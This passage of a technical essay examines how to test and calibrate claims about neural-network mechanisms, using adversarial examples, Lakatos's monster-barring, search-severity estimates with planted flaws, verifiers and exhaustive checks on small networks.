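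Networks in use also receive inputs unlike their training data. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the example of an unedited photograph of an overturned school bus on a wintry road, which a classifier labeled "snowplow". People also create strange inputs on purpose. *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (Buckner, 2020) describes an experiment in which a woman wore glasses with a specially designed pattern, and a face-recognition network identified her as a male colleague 88% of the time.

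Strange inputs can also separate things that always go together in ordinary data. For example, only unusual lists could show whether the bracket counter averaged brackets or tracked depth. In Lakatos's (1963) *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, a dialogue about how mathematics develops, a pupil makes the general argument that the way to learn about a healthy body is to study it when it is ill.

These arguments are convincing for implementation claims, such as "this part multiplies its inputs". They are weaker for functional labels such as "French". Somebody chose that label after looking at examples, not by reading it from the weights, so the evidence for it comes from a particular range of inputs, even if nobody wrote the range down.

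### The case for normal conditions

A heart filled with air can't pump blood properly, but that doesn't refute the claim that the heart pumps blood, which describes what it does inside a living body. By the same reasoning, a description of a network's mechanism covers how the network works on the kind of input it was trained to handle, so its response to random noise doesn't count against the description.

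A well-known definition of mechanisms supports this view. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines them as entities and activities organized to produce regular changes from set-up conditions to termination conditions. One of its examples is a nerve cell that releases molecules, which diffuse across a gap and bind to receptors on the next cell. If the set-up conditions are part of the description, the description doesn't cover what happens when the gap has dried out.

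Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, calls a generalization invariant if it would continue to hold under some range of changes that includes interventions on the quantities it relates. That range is its domain of invariance. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, and it fails at extremely high pressures, where forces between the molecules become important. Woodward argues that the law still explains why an ordinary gas in a rigid container gains pressure when heated, because it correctly predicts what the pressure would have been at other temperatures.

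On his account, a researcher doesn't need to know exactly where a generalization fails before using it. Physicists explained many things with Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism before they knew where those equations fail.

On Woodward's account, a failure can count against a claim even if the input is unnatural. He gives the example of a barometer whose reading falls before storms because low atmospheric pressure causes both. To find out whether the reading itself causes storms, he imagines setting the dial at random and driving a nail through it to hold it there. Barometers aren't normally used this way, but this is a good way to show that the reading doesn't cause storms.

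An edited input can do the same for a network. Suppose a unit is labeled "detects the digit 3", but its activation changes whenever a program alters the pixels at the edge of the image and not when the program alters the digit. The label is then wrong about what drives the unit, even if it fits every ordinary image. This failure is more serious than the gas law's at high pressure, where temperature still affects pressure but another force also matters.

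Normal conditions are also harder to define for a network than for a heart. Conditions inside a healthy body are fairly stable, but developers may train a network on one collection of images and use it on another. The overturned bus is probably abnormal relative to the training data, but if "normal" covers whatever the network receives in use, even the patterned glasses may be normal.

### Stating the domain before the search

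The danger of deciding afterwards is that a researcher can exclude each counterexample as it appears. Lakatos illustrates this with a formula that Leonhard Euler noticed in the 18th century. For a cube and many other solids with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. The pupils in the dialogue guess that this is true of all polyhedra, then find exceptions:

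| Solid | Corners | Edges | Faces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Two tetrahedra joined along an edge | 6 | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Star-shaped solid | 12 | 30 | 12 | −6 |
| Picture frame | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |

A pupil called Delta defends the formula by changing the definition of a polyhedron. He says the hollow cube is two polyhedra, one inside the other. To exclude the joined tetrahedra, he requires exactly two faces to meet at each edge. He rejects the star-shaped solid because the edges of its faces cross, and he invents a condition about flat cross-sections to exclude the picture frame. Another pupil, Alpha, sarcastically proposes defining a polyhedron as anything that fits the formula.

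The teacher calls Delta's method monster-barring. It can rescue the formula from any counterexample, but only by inventing a new definition each time.

A researcher can protect the claim "this unit detects the digit 3" by dismissing every input that breaks it. If the unit fires on static, they say static isn't a digit. If it misses a 3 with a decorative tail, they say nobody writes a 3 like that. Eventually "a normal 3" means any 3 that the unit detects.

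Stating the domain in advance prevents this. The researcher could limit the claim to white-on-black images that at least four out of five people recognize as a single handwritten character. The static is then irrelevant, but the 3 with a tail counts against the claim if enough people recognize it.

A claim with a stated domain can still be of little use, because a researcher could choose a domain so narrow that the claim is almost sure to survive testing. In *Proofs and Refutations (II)*, Lakatos has a pupil retreat to the claim that Euler's formula holds for all convex polyhedra, meaning those without dents or holes. The teacher replies that this restriction may exclude many solids that fit the formula, and still doesn't guarantee that it holds for the rest.

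An input should therefore count against a claim only if it falls within the domain the researcher stated beforehand. The arguments about weights and normal conditions help decide how wide that domain should be. A researcher who derives an exact formula should claim it for all inputs, but one who labels a feature from examples of ordinary text has reason to claim the label only for similar text. If a researcher worked from weights alone and stated no domain, readers can fairly assume the claim covers every input the network accepts, because the evidence gives no narrower limit.

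### Patterns that look meaningless to people

An input that looks unnatural to people may still contain patterns that are common in natural data. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) call the predictive but fragile patterns described earlier "non-robust features" and argue that people can't make sense of them. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), which challenges their account, robust features usually include recognizable edges and color combinations, while non-robust ones look like noise.

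As described earlier, a network trained only on mislabeled attack images learned to classify ordinary ones. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes two versions of this experiment. In one, only the non-robust features predicted the training label. In the other, the visible object also predicted the label, but the label didn't match the object's true class. The network still learned to use non-robust features in the second version.

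Buckner describes a further experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks and used its final-layer activations to create a dataset meant to lack non-robust features. Networks trained on this dataset were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary images. Communications of the ACM reports that Haohan Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University similarly found that networks performed worse when the images lacked fine detail.

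If this account is right, we can't dismiss an attack image just because it looks like a dog covered in faint noise. The noise may contain a pattern that also occurs in ordinary photographs of cats. If that pattern activates a unit labeled "detects cat ears", the label may misdescribe what the unit detects in those photographs too, even though testing on them hadn't revealed the mistake.

A pattern can be real even if people can't see it. Buckner gives the example of animals with four types of color receptor, which can see contrasts in a bird's feathers that most people can't.

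According to Buckner, even researchers who doubted the conclusions of Ilyas and colleagues largely replicated their results. One critic, Eric Wallace, argued that information had leaked from the first network into the second through the labels of the attack images. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, but replied that only non-robust features could have leaked this way. The reply is a convincing argument that such features carry useful information, but it doesn't follow that every successful attack uses them.

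Other researchers have divided non-robust features into types. Gabriel Goh described collections of weak features that become robust and useful when combined, and mixtures of a useful, robust feature with a useless, fragile one. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes small patterns that are entangled with robust features from accidents of the dataset that are independent of them. It argues that the entangled ones may be easier to interpret than the attacks suggest. They may also do less to undermine a unit's label, since "detects cat ears" is more accurate for a unit that responds to a fine texture found on ears than for one that responds to a camera's watermark.

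Some adversarial inputs may exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights rather than patterns in the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls these "adversarial bugs". Such an input refutes a claim about all possible images, but it is poor evidence about ordinary images.

One way to look for a bug is to try the input on networks trained on the same data from other random starting weights. A bug is a good explanation if the input fools only the original network, while a pattern in the data is more likely if it fools them all. Neither result is conclusive, because networks can share a weakness if they happen to arrange their features in the same way, as some of Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks did.

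### Artefacts

Buckner thinks that some non-robust features may be artefacts rather than real patterns in the world or random noise. An artefact is a regular pattern that arises when an instrument processes a signal. For example, a train's horn seems to change pitch as the train passes. Someone who doesn't know about the Doppler effect may conclude that the horn itself has changed, but knowing about the effect lets a listener use the shift to work out the train's speed.

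Buckner's other example is closer to what a network does. A signal can be approximated by adding up smooth waves, but where the signal jumps, the approximation overshoots. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is, but it gives the wrong height for the signal. Buckner notes that the overshoot could be helpful for measuring the timing of a heartbeat and dangerous for calibrating the voltage of a pacemaker.

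The same distinction applies to mechanism claims. Suppose a unit responds to an artefact that appears whenever earlier layers process a photograph of a cat. The unit's activity may predict cats in ordinary photographs even though the unit doesn't detect ears. An optimized image that produces the artefact without a cat refutes the claim that the unit detects ears, but not the claim that its activity predicts cats in ordinary photographs.

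Buckner suggests comparing networks with different designs to see which features appear in all of them, since those are less likely to be artefacts. He points out that researchers need some idea of which design choices produce which features, or they won't know what to vary.

### When the network had no good answer to give

A strange answer may also come from the limits of the task. Firestone applies a distinction from psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. For example, a native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the right form of the verb.

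An image classifier can only choose from a fixed list of labels, so it may label a pattern of noise "crossword puzzle" but can't output "a noisy pattern that looks slightly like a crossword puzzle". Zhou and Firestone gave people the same restriction by asking them to choose from a few labels for fooling images. People chose the classifier's label more often than they would have by chance.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* re-analysed these data, and its reviewers noted that the agreement was still significantly above chance. This suggests that some of the classifier's answers are less arbitrary than they look, but not that people and networks process the images in the same way.

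Differences between eyes and cameras may also make an attack look stranger than it is. Firestone describes an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, who searched for changes to images that would still fool networks after the images passed through a model of the human retina. To make the networks classify a cat as a dog, the search had to add features that also looked doglike to people. People who saw the image only briefly tended to call it a dog.

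A failure isn't necessarily superficial. Firestone recommends removing the suspected limitation and testing again. He also describes a study in which nine networks had to judge whether two shapes were the same, and did no better, or barely better, than chance. People find this task easy, and both people and networks could answer only "same" or "different", so a restricted choice of labels can't explain the networks' failure.

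We can often test a mechanism claim by measuring the internal part it describes instead of the network's output. A digit classifier's answer to an image of static reveals little, because none of its ten possible answers is right. But if the claim is that a particular unit computes $h(x)$, we can still compare that unit's value with $h(x)$ for the image.

### Judging a counterexample

Suppose a phone app uses a network to work out which way up a photograph is. Skies are usually bright, so the network compares the top of the picture with the bottom. From the weights, a researcher concludes that one unit computes $T - B$, the mean brightness of the top half minus that of the bottom half, with brightness running from 0 to 1. The researcher claims that the unit's output is within 0.02 of $T - B$ for any photograph taken with a phone.

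The weights also contain a faint alternating pattern, a tenth as strong as the main one, which the researcher has dismissed as noise. The unit's full formula is

$$f = (T - B) + 0.1\,c$$

where $c$ is the mean brightness of the even-numbered rows of pixels minus that of the odd-numbered rows. In most photographs, neighboring rows are almost equally bright, so $c$ is close to 0. A search over pixel values finds an image of black and white stripes, each one row high. For this image, $T - B$ is 0 and $c$ is 1, so the unit returns 0.1, which is an error of five times the tolerance.

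The researcher should first check whether the input is inside the claim's stated domain. The claim covers photographs taken with a phone, and a program produced this image, so the image isn't yet a counterexample. If the claim had covered every possible image, it would already be false, and further checks would only show how much the failure matters.

To find out whether any real input can produce the failure, the researcher prints the stripes and photographs them many times. The lens blurs them, and the rows rarely line up with the camera's pixels, but in the best attempt $c$ reaches 0.3 and the unit's error is 0.03. This is a photograph taken with a phone, so the claim is false. People rarely photograph printed stripes, but the claim was about any photograph. If $c$ had never risen above 0.15, the error would have stayed within the tolerance and the claim would have survived this attack.

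It also matters whether the described mechanism still works on the input or another has replaced it. On the striped photograph, the two terms measured separately are 0 for $T - B$, which is correct, and 0.03 for the alternating pattern. The unit therefore does what the researcher described, but it also responds to the alternating pattern, which the researcher left out.

The unit could instead have returned the correct value while a later part of the network, which responds to printed pages, determined the app's answer. The claim about the unit would then be true, but a claim that this unit alone decides the orientation would be false. The app's answer doesn't show which case occurred, because stripes have no right way up.

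Finally, the researcher should look for the same failure in natural inputs that are close to the unnatural one in whatever causes the failure (here, $c$), not just in appearance. A window blind seen from a distance may have a high $c$ even though the room around it looks nothing like a sheet of printed stripes.

The error exceeds 0.02 when $c$ is above 0.2 or below −0.2. Suppose this happens in 4 of 500 photographs of blinds and in none of 500 other photographs. The failure is then rare, but it happens without anyone staging it. It could also affect the app's answer. If $T - B$ is −0.01 and $c$ is 0.3, the unit returns 0.02, which has the wrong sign.

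If none of the photographs of blinds had exceeded the limit, the failure would matter mainly where somebody has a reason to cause it deliberately. People are more likely to want to fool a face-recognition system than an app that rotates photographs.

### Restricting the claim afterwards

The original claim remains false, but the researcher can replace it with a narrower one. This is legitimate if the narrower claim makes a new prediction that could fail, as Popper required, and if the researcher has a reason for the limit besides the counterexample.

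"Any phone photograph except printed stripes" meets neither condition. It is monster-barring, because the researcher will have to exclude the blinds too when they turn up, and then perhaps corduroy. "Any photograph with a clear blue sky" is more like the retreat to convex polyhedra. The narrower claim may well be true, but it excludes most of the photographs for which the original claim was right.

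Limiting the claim to photographs with $c$ between −0.2 and 0.2 is much better, because the reason for the limit comes from the weights. It also leads to the new prediction that stripes one row high should cause an error but stripes two rows high should not, because each color then covers equal numbers of even and odd rows. The two patterns look almost the same, so the prediction is unlikely to come true by luck.

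Euler's formula has a similar solution. The first step of the proof in Lakatos's dialogue is to imagine that the polyhedron is made of thin rubber, remove one face and stretch the rest flat. This can't be done with the hollow cube, which is a reason to exclude it that doesn't depend on whether the formula holds for it. The teacher objects to simply listing exceptions because that ignores the proof. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) points out that the formula did turn out to pick out a class worth naming, the polyhedra that can be deformed into a sphere.

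Something outside the network can also justify limiting the claim. If the app rejects strongly striped photographs before they reach the network, the researcher can reasonably limit the claim to the photographs that get through and test the new claim on those.

Even a legitimate restriction may not improve the explanation. Woodward makes this point with general relativity, which physicists expect to fail at extremely small distances. Adding "except at extremely small distances" to the theory wouldn't improve its explanation of why the sun bends starlight. A better theory would also predict what happens at those distances.

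In our example, we already have the better theory. The formula $(T - B) + 0.1c$ gives the right value for stripes of any strength, so it is more informative than $T - B$ with a limit on $c$. The researcher might still prefer the shorter formula because it is easier to use, or because nobody needs to know what the unit does with stripes.

A researcher who restricts the domain should run a new search inside it. The first search looked for the largest error, so it may have found the stripes and missed smaller failures that also exceed the tolerance.

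## What is learned when no counterexample is found?

When a researcher searches a claim's stated domain and finds no counterexample, how much this supports the claim depends on whether the search would have found one if one existed.

### The largest error found

Anyone can measure the error on each input that a search tries. The worst error in the whole domain must be at least as large as the largest of these:

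$$\max_{x \in X} |f(x) - h(x)| \ \ge\ \max_{x\ \text{tried}} |f(x) - h(x)|$$

The largest error a search finds is a lower bound on the worst error. A longer search can raise this bound, but only a proof or an exhaustive check can give an upper bound.

In the worked example, the claim allows an error of at most 0.05, and $x_3$ can be as large as 2.5. A search that stopped at $x_3 = 2$ would find errors only up to 0.04 and no counterexample, although the worst error is 0.0625.

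For quantities where lower is worse, the search gives an upper bound instead. When Ladner and Althoff searched for the smallest overlap between a sentence's features before and after rewording, the lowest overlap they found was an upper bound on the true minimum.

A search that finds no counterexample doesn't give a probability either, because the prompts it tries are not a random sample. A program may try 77,000 prompts, but each is a slightly altered version of an earlier one, so they may all come from one small part of the domain.

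### What random samples can show

Random sampling does give a probability. If a fraction $p$ of inputs fail, the chance that $n$ independent samples contain no failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A researcher who finds no failures in 3,000 samples can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. If the rate were any higher, at least 95% of such samples would have contained a failure.

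This limit applies only to the distribution the researcher sampled. A sample of 3,000 sentences from Wikipedia provides no evidence about how often the claim fails on Python code.

It also doesn't apply to inputs chosen because they fail. Suppose a feature labeled "French text" also fires on any text containing a certain product code, which appears in one text in a billion. The chance that 3,000 random texts include the code is about 3 in a million, so the sample will almost certainly miss it. The researcher's limit of 0.1% will also be correct. But anyone who knows the code can make the feature misfire every time, and the claim that it fires only on French is false.

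### How a search misses counterexamples

A gradient search can't make progress where the gradient is zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports gradients of exactly zero in some classifiers of ballot images, because the classifiers were so confident that their tiny gradients were rounded to zero. In a classifier with two answers, if the right answer's score is ahead by $d$, the gradient of the usual training loss has a size of about $e^{-d}$. At $d = 110$ this is about $10^{-48}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The scores still change with the input, so a search that uses the difference between them can continue.

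A search for false alarms also has no gradient to follow while the feature is inactive. Maximizing the sum that the feature compares with its threshold helps, because this sum changes even when the feature is inactive.

Other networks have misleading slopes. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examines a defence (a method intended to make a network resist adversarial examples) in which each layer keeps only its largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations are kept and make the output jump, so the slope at one point is a poor guide to the output a short distance away.

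The original evaluation of the defence used attacks of 20 to 40 steps and reported that one version still classified 50.0% of attacked images correctly. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each step, which smoothed out the jumps and reduced accuracy to 0.16%. TopK autoencoders select features in a similar way, so a search that targets their features may need similar smoothing.

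The claimed function $h$ may have no slope either. For nesting depth, $h$ is a program that counts brackets, so a gradient search gets no information about how small changes would affect the count. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe a general method for such cases, which is to calculate the output with the real function and the gradient with a smooth approximation of it. This gradient is slightly wrong, so the search often needs more steps.

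A search can also miss a counterexample by starting in the wrong places. If only 1% of random starting points lead to a counterexample, 20 starts will all miss it 82% of the time. It takes about 300 starts to bring this down to 5%. Stopping early has a similar effect. The attack on a language model's parts did about 48 times as much damage after 320 steps as after 20.

Finally, the search may maximize the wrong objective. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines a defence that adds a "dummy" class for each real class. If the dummy for "cat" gets the highest score, the classifier answers "cat". A standard attack on a picture of a cat tries to raise the score of any other class above that of "cat", and training has made the cat dummy the easiest one to raise. The attack then achieves its objective while the classifier still gives the right answer. When the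 search instead lowered the scores of both the real class and its dummy, measured accuracy under attack fell from 58.61% to 29.52%.

The same mistake is easy to make with a claim about a mechanism. If the claim is about one unit's value but the search maximizes changes in the network's final answer, the search may cause many wrong answers without ever testing the claim.

### Defences that looked robust

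Failed searches have often misled researchers testing defences against adversarial examples. A defence's reported robustness is usually the share of images on which an attack failed, so it depends on how good the attack is.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference accepted in 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning their design left attackers without a useful gradient. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

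By 2020, researchers were testing nearly all new defences with attacks designed specifically for them. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences and got around all of them. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original tests. But no single attack would have worked on all thirteen, which is a reason to distrust an off-the-shelf search that finds nothing.

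Similar errors have continued. One family of defences "purifies" an image before classifying it, to remove any adversarial change. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a purifier whose accuracy under attack was first reported as 70.64%, then re-estimated at about 46.84% by later researchers who used the purifier's full gradient. *TARO* (2026) re-tests both versions of another purifier, CLIPure, and finds that their accuracy drops to 0.0%, from reported figures of 91.1% and 88.0%.

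The error in the CLIPure test is easy to make. CLIPure runs a small optimization on each image, and the earlier attack treated the resulting corrections as constants, although they depend on the image. Suppose a purifier subtracts $1.5z$ from a number $z$, leaving $-0.5z$. The true slope is −0.5, so raising $z$ lowers the result. Treating the correction as a constant makes the slope appear to be 1, so the search moves $z$ in the wrong direction.

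*TARO* also proposes a rival defence, which is a motive for making CLIPure look weak. However, anyone with the network can check a successful attack image by image. *TARO*'s best accuracy for its own defence in the same test, 87.5%, is harder to check, because it is again the share of images on which a search failed.

Some defences have held up. Athalye and colleagues found no obfuscated gradients in a network trained on attacked images, and their attacks didn't contradict its inventors' claims. Several of the broken defences were also designed to make gradients hard to use, which is uncommon in networks whose mechanisms researchers want to explain. We therefore can't tell from the history of these defences how often a search that finds no counterexample to a mechanism claim has missed one.

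Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a gradient search isn't working properly:

- An attack with one step does better than an attack with many.
- An attack that doesn't use gradients does better than one that does.
- The attack still fails on some inputs when it may change them without limit.
- Random sampling finds failures that the gradient search missed.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack more successful.

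The last sign is easy to check for a mechanism claim. In the worked example, raising the limit on $x_3$ from 2.5 to 25 increases the worst error from 0.0625 to 6.25. If the search still returns 0.04, something is wrong with the search. *Keep It Real* (2025) uses another check, replacing a defence's gradient with random noise. The attack did about as well as before, which suggests the gradient gave it little useful information.

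A search that passes these checks may still be poor. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs don't cover every case of obfuscated gradients. Researchers had begun to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound.

### Finding failures that random sampling missed

A better search may use a candidate explanation to decide where to look. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) did this in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. They studied recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and update a list of numbers called the state. The networks had learned to accept strings that follow a rule and reject the rest.

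Their explanations were finite automata, machines with a limited number of states and a table giving the next state for each current state and symbol. They built these from the network's classifications and internal states, rather than from its weights. An algorithm called L* runs the network on selected strings, then constructs a candidate automaton, the smallest that fits the resulting classifications. Another procedure builds a second automaton by dividing the network's internal states into a few coarse regions and recording how each symbol moves the network between them.

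If the two automata disagree about a string, at least one of them is wrong about the network, so the program runs the network on the string to see which. If the L* automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample, and L* revises its automaton. Otherwise, the program splits one of the regions and compares the automata again. Every counterexample it reports is genuine, because the network itself has classified the string.

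Weiss and colleagues tested a network trained to recognize balanced parentheses scattered among letters. It classified all 44,697 training strings correctly. They gave their method and random sampling 400 seconds each to find errors in the proposed automata. With their method, the automaton came to handle parentheses nested eight deep, and the search then found an unbalanced string that the network accepts. With random sampling, the automaton reached a depth of only two, and the search found no such string.

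They found similar errors in three networks that had scored 100% on both their training and test strings:

| What the network should accept | Training strings | Test strings | A string it wrongly accepts | Time to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | 40,000 | 2,000 | `25.net` | 1.6 seconds |
| The digits 1 to 5 in order, among letters | 20,000 | 2,000 | `aca11` | 85.4 seconds |
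| Unnested lists in JSON, a data format | 20,000 | 2,000 | `[[,]` | 7.1 seconds |

Random sampling for 400 seconds found no counterexample for the email network beyond the one Weiss and colleagues had supplied at the start. The network classified all 2,000 test strings correctly, which by the 3/n rule limits its error rate to about 0.15%, but only for strings like those in the test set. Half of these were valid addresses, and half were valid addresses with a few characters altered. Strings like `25.net`, which has no @ sign, were probably rare among them.

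The digit network shows the danger of stopping a search early. After 9.5 seconds, L* proposed exactly the automaton for the intended rule. The search took another 85.4 seconds to find a counterexample, `aca11`, which contains no digit other than 1. If Weiss and colleagues had stopped after one more minute, they would have found no counterexample and might have concluded that the network had learned the rule.

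Their method can also stop too soon on its own, because it ends when the two automata agree. Weiss and colleagues note that this agreement doesn't guarantee that either automaton is equivalent to the network. In one experiment, the method accepted a two-state automaton that turned out to match the network poorly.

### How severe was the test?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test is a good way to judge a search that finds no counterexample. She argues that passing a test supports a claim only to the extent that the test would probably have exposed a flaw in the claim if there were one. A search that would rarely find a counterexample even if one existed is not a severe test, however long it ran.

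We can put this in terms of the likelihood ratio used earlier, although Mayo doesn't measure support in this way. Let $r$ be the chance that the search finds a counterexample when the claim is false. If the claim is true, the search is certain to find nothing, so

$$\frac{P(\text{nothing found} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{nothing found} \mid \text{claim false})} = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

If $r$ is 4%, the ratio is 1.04, so the failed search provides almost no evidence for the claim. The ratio rises to 20 if $r$ is 95%.

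To estimate $r$, researchers can plant known flaws and count how many the search recovers. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, did this for defences of image classifiers:

1. Take a test image, and sample some images very close to it and others at the edge of the distance that the attack is allowed to move.
2. Keep the defended network, but replace its last layer with a new one that separates the close images from those at the edge.
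3. Run the original attack on the modified network, and check whether it finds an image that the new layer puts in the other group.

The images at the edge guarantee that a counterexample exists. For eleven of thirteen published defences, the original attack succeeded on fewer than 95% of the test images.

In one case the attack succeeded on only 4% of the planted flaws. Zimmermann and colleagues found a mistake in the code that let part of the network change during the attack. After they fixed it and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack recovered every planted flaw. When they ran the repaired attack on the original defence, the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%, confirming that the first attack had been too weak, as the 4% result had indicated.

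They also compared each attack with random sampling. If random sampling finds the planted flaws as often as the attack does, the flaws are too easy to find to test the attack. With one defence, random sampling succeeded more than 75% of the time, and a faulty attack passed the test. If the flaws are too well hidden, even a good attack may miss them. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with a very hard test and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, then checking that random sampling still does much worse.

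### A calibration for a mechanism claim

The same method works for mechanism claims. Suppose a researcher claims that a unit multiplies two of its inputs to within 0.05, and a search finds no counterexample. The researcher makes 40 copies of the network and adds a term to the unit's output in each. The term is zero except in one region of the claim's domain, where it reaches 0.2. The region is wide in 20 copies and narrow in the other 20. The researcher checks that the altered unit breaks the claim in that region, then runs the same search on every copy, with the same number of steps and starting points.

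Suppose these are the results:

| Planted flaws | Search finds | Random sampling finds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 wide | 20 | 3 |
| 20 narrow | 14 | 0 |
| All 40 | 34 | 3 |

The search recovers 34 of the 40 flaws, so $r$ is about 0.85 and the likelihood ratio is about 1/0.15, or 6.7. If the researcher had thought the claim as likely to be true as false, they should now give it a probability of about 87%. With only 40 planted flaws, the estimate is rough. A 95% confidence interval for the recovery rate runs from about 71% to 93%, which corresponds to likelihood ratios from about 3.4 to 14.

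The average also hides a difference between the two kinds of flaw. For narrow flaws, the recovery rate is 70% and the ratio is only 3.3. The search missed none of the wide flaws, but with 20 trials the true miss rate could be as high as 14%. If the researcher has reason to expect narrow flaws, the lower ratio is the one to use.

Running the search again may help. If each run had an independent 70% chance of finding a given narrow flaw, all three of three runs would miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if the gradient is flat around the six flaws that the search missed, every run may miss the same six. The researcher can check this by repeating the search from new starting points on the six copies that contain them. If the search keeps failing, the researcher needs a different search method rather than more search time.

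A good score doesn't rule out every mistake. Zimmermann and colleagues describe an attack that found all the planted flaws but gave a misleading result on the original defence. The researchers had set the attack to move images away from the network's own answer instead of the right answer, so when the network already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test didn't reveal this because the modified network classified every starting image correctly. A test of a mechanism claim would similarly fail to reveal that the search was reading the wrong unit in the original network if it read the right one in the copies.

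A more basic limitation is that the planted flaws may be unlike the real ones. An extra term confined to one region is a poor imitation of interference, where thousands of small terms add up. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) also proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient search can find certain planted flaws.

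Researchers can get more realistic flaws by altering the claim instead of the network. They remove a term that they know the network computes, then check whether the search finds an input that exposes the omission. For a bilinear layer, they can calculate the worst error in advance. If the largest eigenvalue missing from the altered claim is 0.5, the worst error for inputs of length up to 2 is exactly $0.5 \times 2^2 = 2$. A search that finds an error of 1.9 is within 5% of the worst case. If it finds only 0.6, there is little reason to trust the same search when it finds nothing wrong with the original claim.

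## How do search results compare with exhaustive checks and proofs?

Even a search that recovers every planted flaw may miss a real one, so only an exhaustive check or a proof can rule out counterexamples.

### The gap between search and proof

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a limit on a network's error over a whole set of inputs. Used together, a search and a verifier enclose the worst error from both sides:

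$$\text{largest error found} \ \le\ \text{worst error} \ \le\ \text{smallest limit proved}$$

The claim is false if the tolerance is below the largest error found, and true if the tolerance is at least as large as the proved limit. A tolerance between the two leaves the question undecided.

The gap between the largest error a search finds and the bound a verifier proves can be wide, because a proof often has to allow for combinations of values that never occur. Suppose a unit returns $x$ for inputs between 0 and 1, and a researcher claims that it returns $x^2$ to within 0.4. A search finds the largest error, 0.25, at $x = 0.5$. A simple verifier bounds the two functions separately. Since $x$ is at most 1 and $x^2$ is at least 0, it can only prove that the error is at most 1. No input makes $x$ equal 1 and $x^2$ equal 0, but the verifier doesn't account for both functions receiving the same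 input. The tolerance of 0.4 lies between 0.25 and 1, so the claim is undecided.

If the verifier splits the range of $x$ into two equal pieces and treats each separately, the limit falls to 0.75. With four pieces it falls to 0.5, and with eight to 0.375, which is low enough to prove the claim. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image gives $2^{784}$ pieces.

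Practical verifiers therefore split only where it seems to help most. In a network with ordinary layers, they can also split on whether a unit's sum is positive or negative, because the unit follows a simple formula in each case. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that verifying such networks exactly is NP-hard, so as far as anyone knows, the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network. A single bilinear layer is a rare exception because its eigenvalues can give the worst error exactly.

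### Checking every input

Some networks have so few possible inputs that nobody needs a search or a verifier. A network that does addition modulo 113, for example, adds two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 if the sum is 113 or more. There are $113^2 = 12{,}769$ pairs, and a computer can run the network on all of them, so the largest error it finds is the worst error the network makes on any input.

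A complete check also works for claims about parts of the network. If a researcher claims that one unit computes a certain function of the two numbers, a program can compare the unit's output with that function's value on every pair.

Checking all 12,769 answers can't show which algorithm the network uses, because different algorithms can get every answer right. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) describes earlier work by Zhong and colleagues, who found that networks may learn either a "clock" or a "pizza" algorithm. Both place the numbers around a circle. The clock algorithm adds the two angles, much as we add hours on a clock face. The pizza algorithm averages the two points and uses the direction of the midpoint.

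How much an exhaustive check reveals depends on the claim it checks. Checking the scores behind a network's answers, and not just the answers, might show whether it uses the pizza algorithm or the clock algorithm. If two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the center and its direction is hard to read. The pizza algorithm should therefore produce weaker scores for such pairs, while the clock algorithm should not. A real network can partly compensate for this weakness by using several circles.

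A complete record of a network's behavior may not explain anything. Zhong and colleagues ran one kind of network on every input to find what its middle layer computes. *Modular addition without black-boxes* argues that the resulting description is equal to what it describes, so it compresses nothing. A list of the network's 12,769 answers, one for each input, would likewise predict the network perfectly without helping anyone understand it.

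Checking every input doesn't test what happens when you change parts of the network. There are usually far too many combinations of units to try removing each one, so a claim that certain units don't matter may still need an adversarial search.

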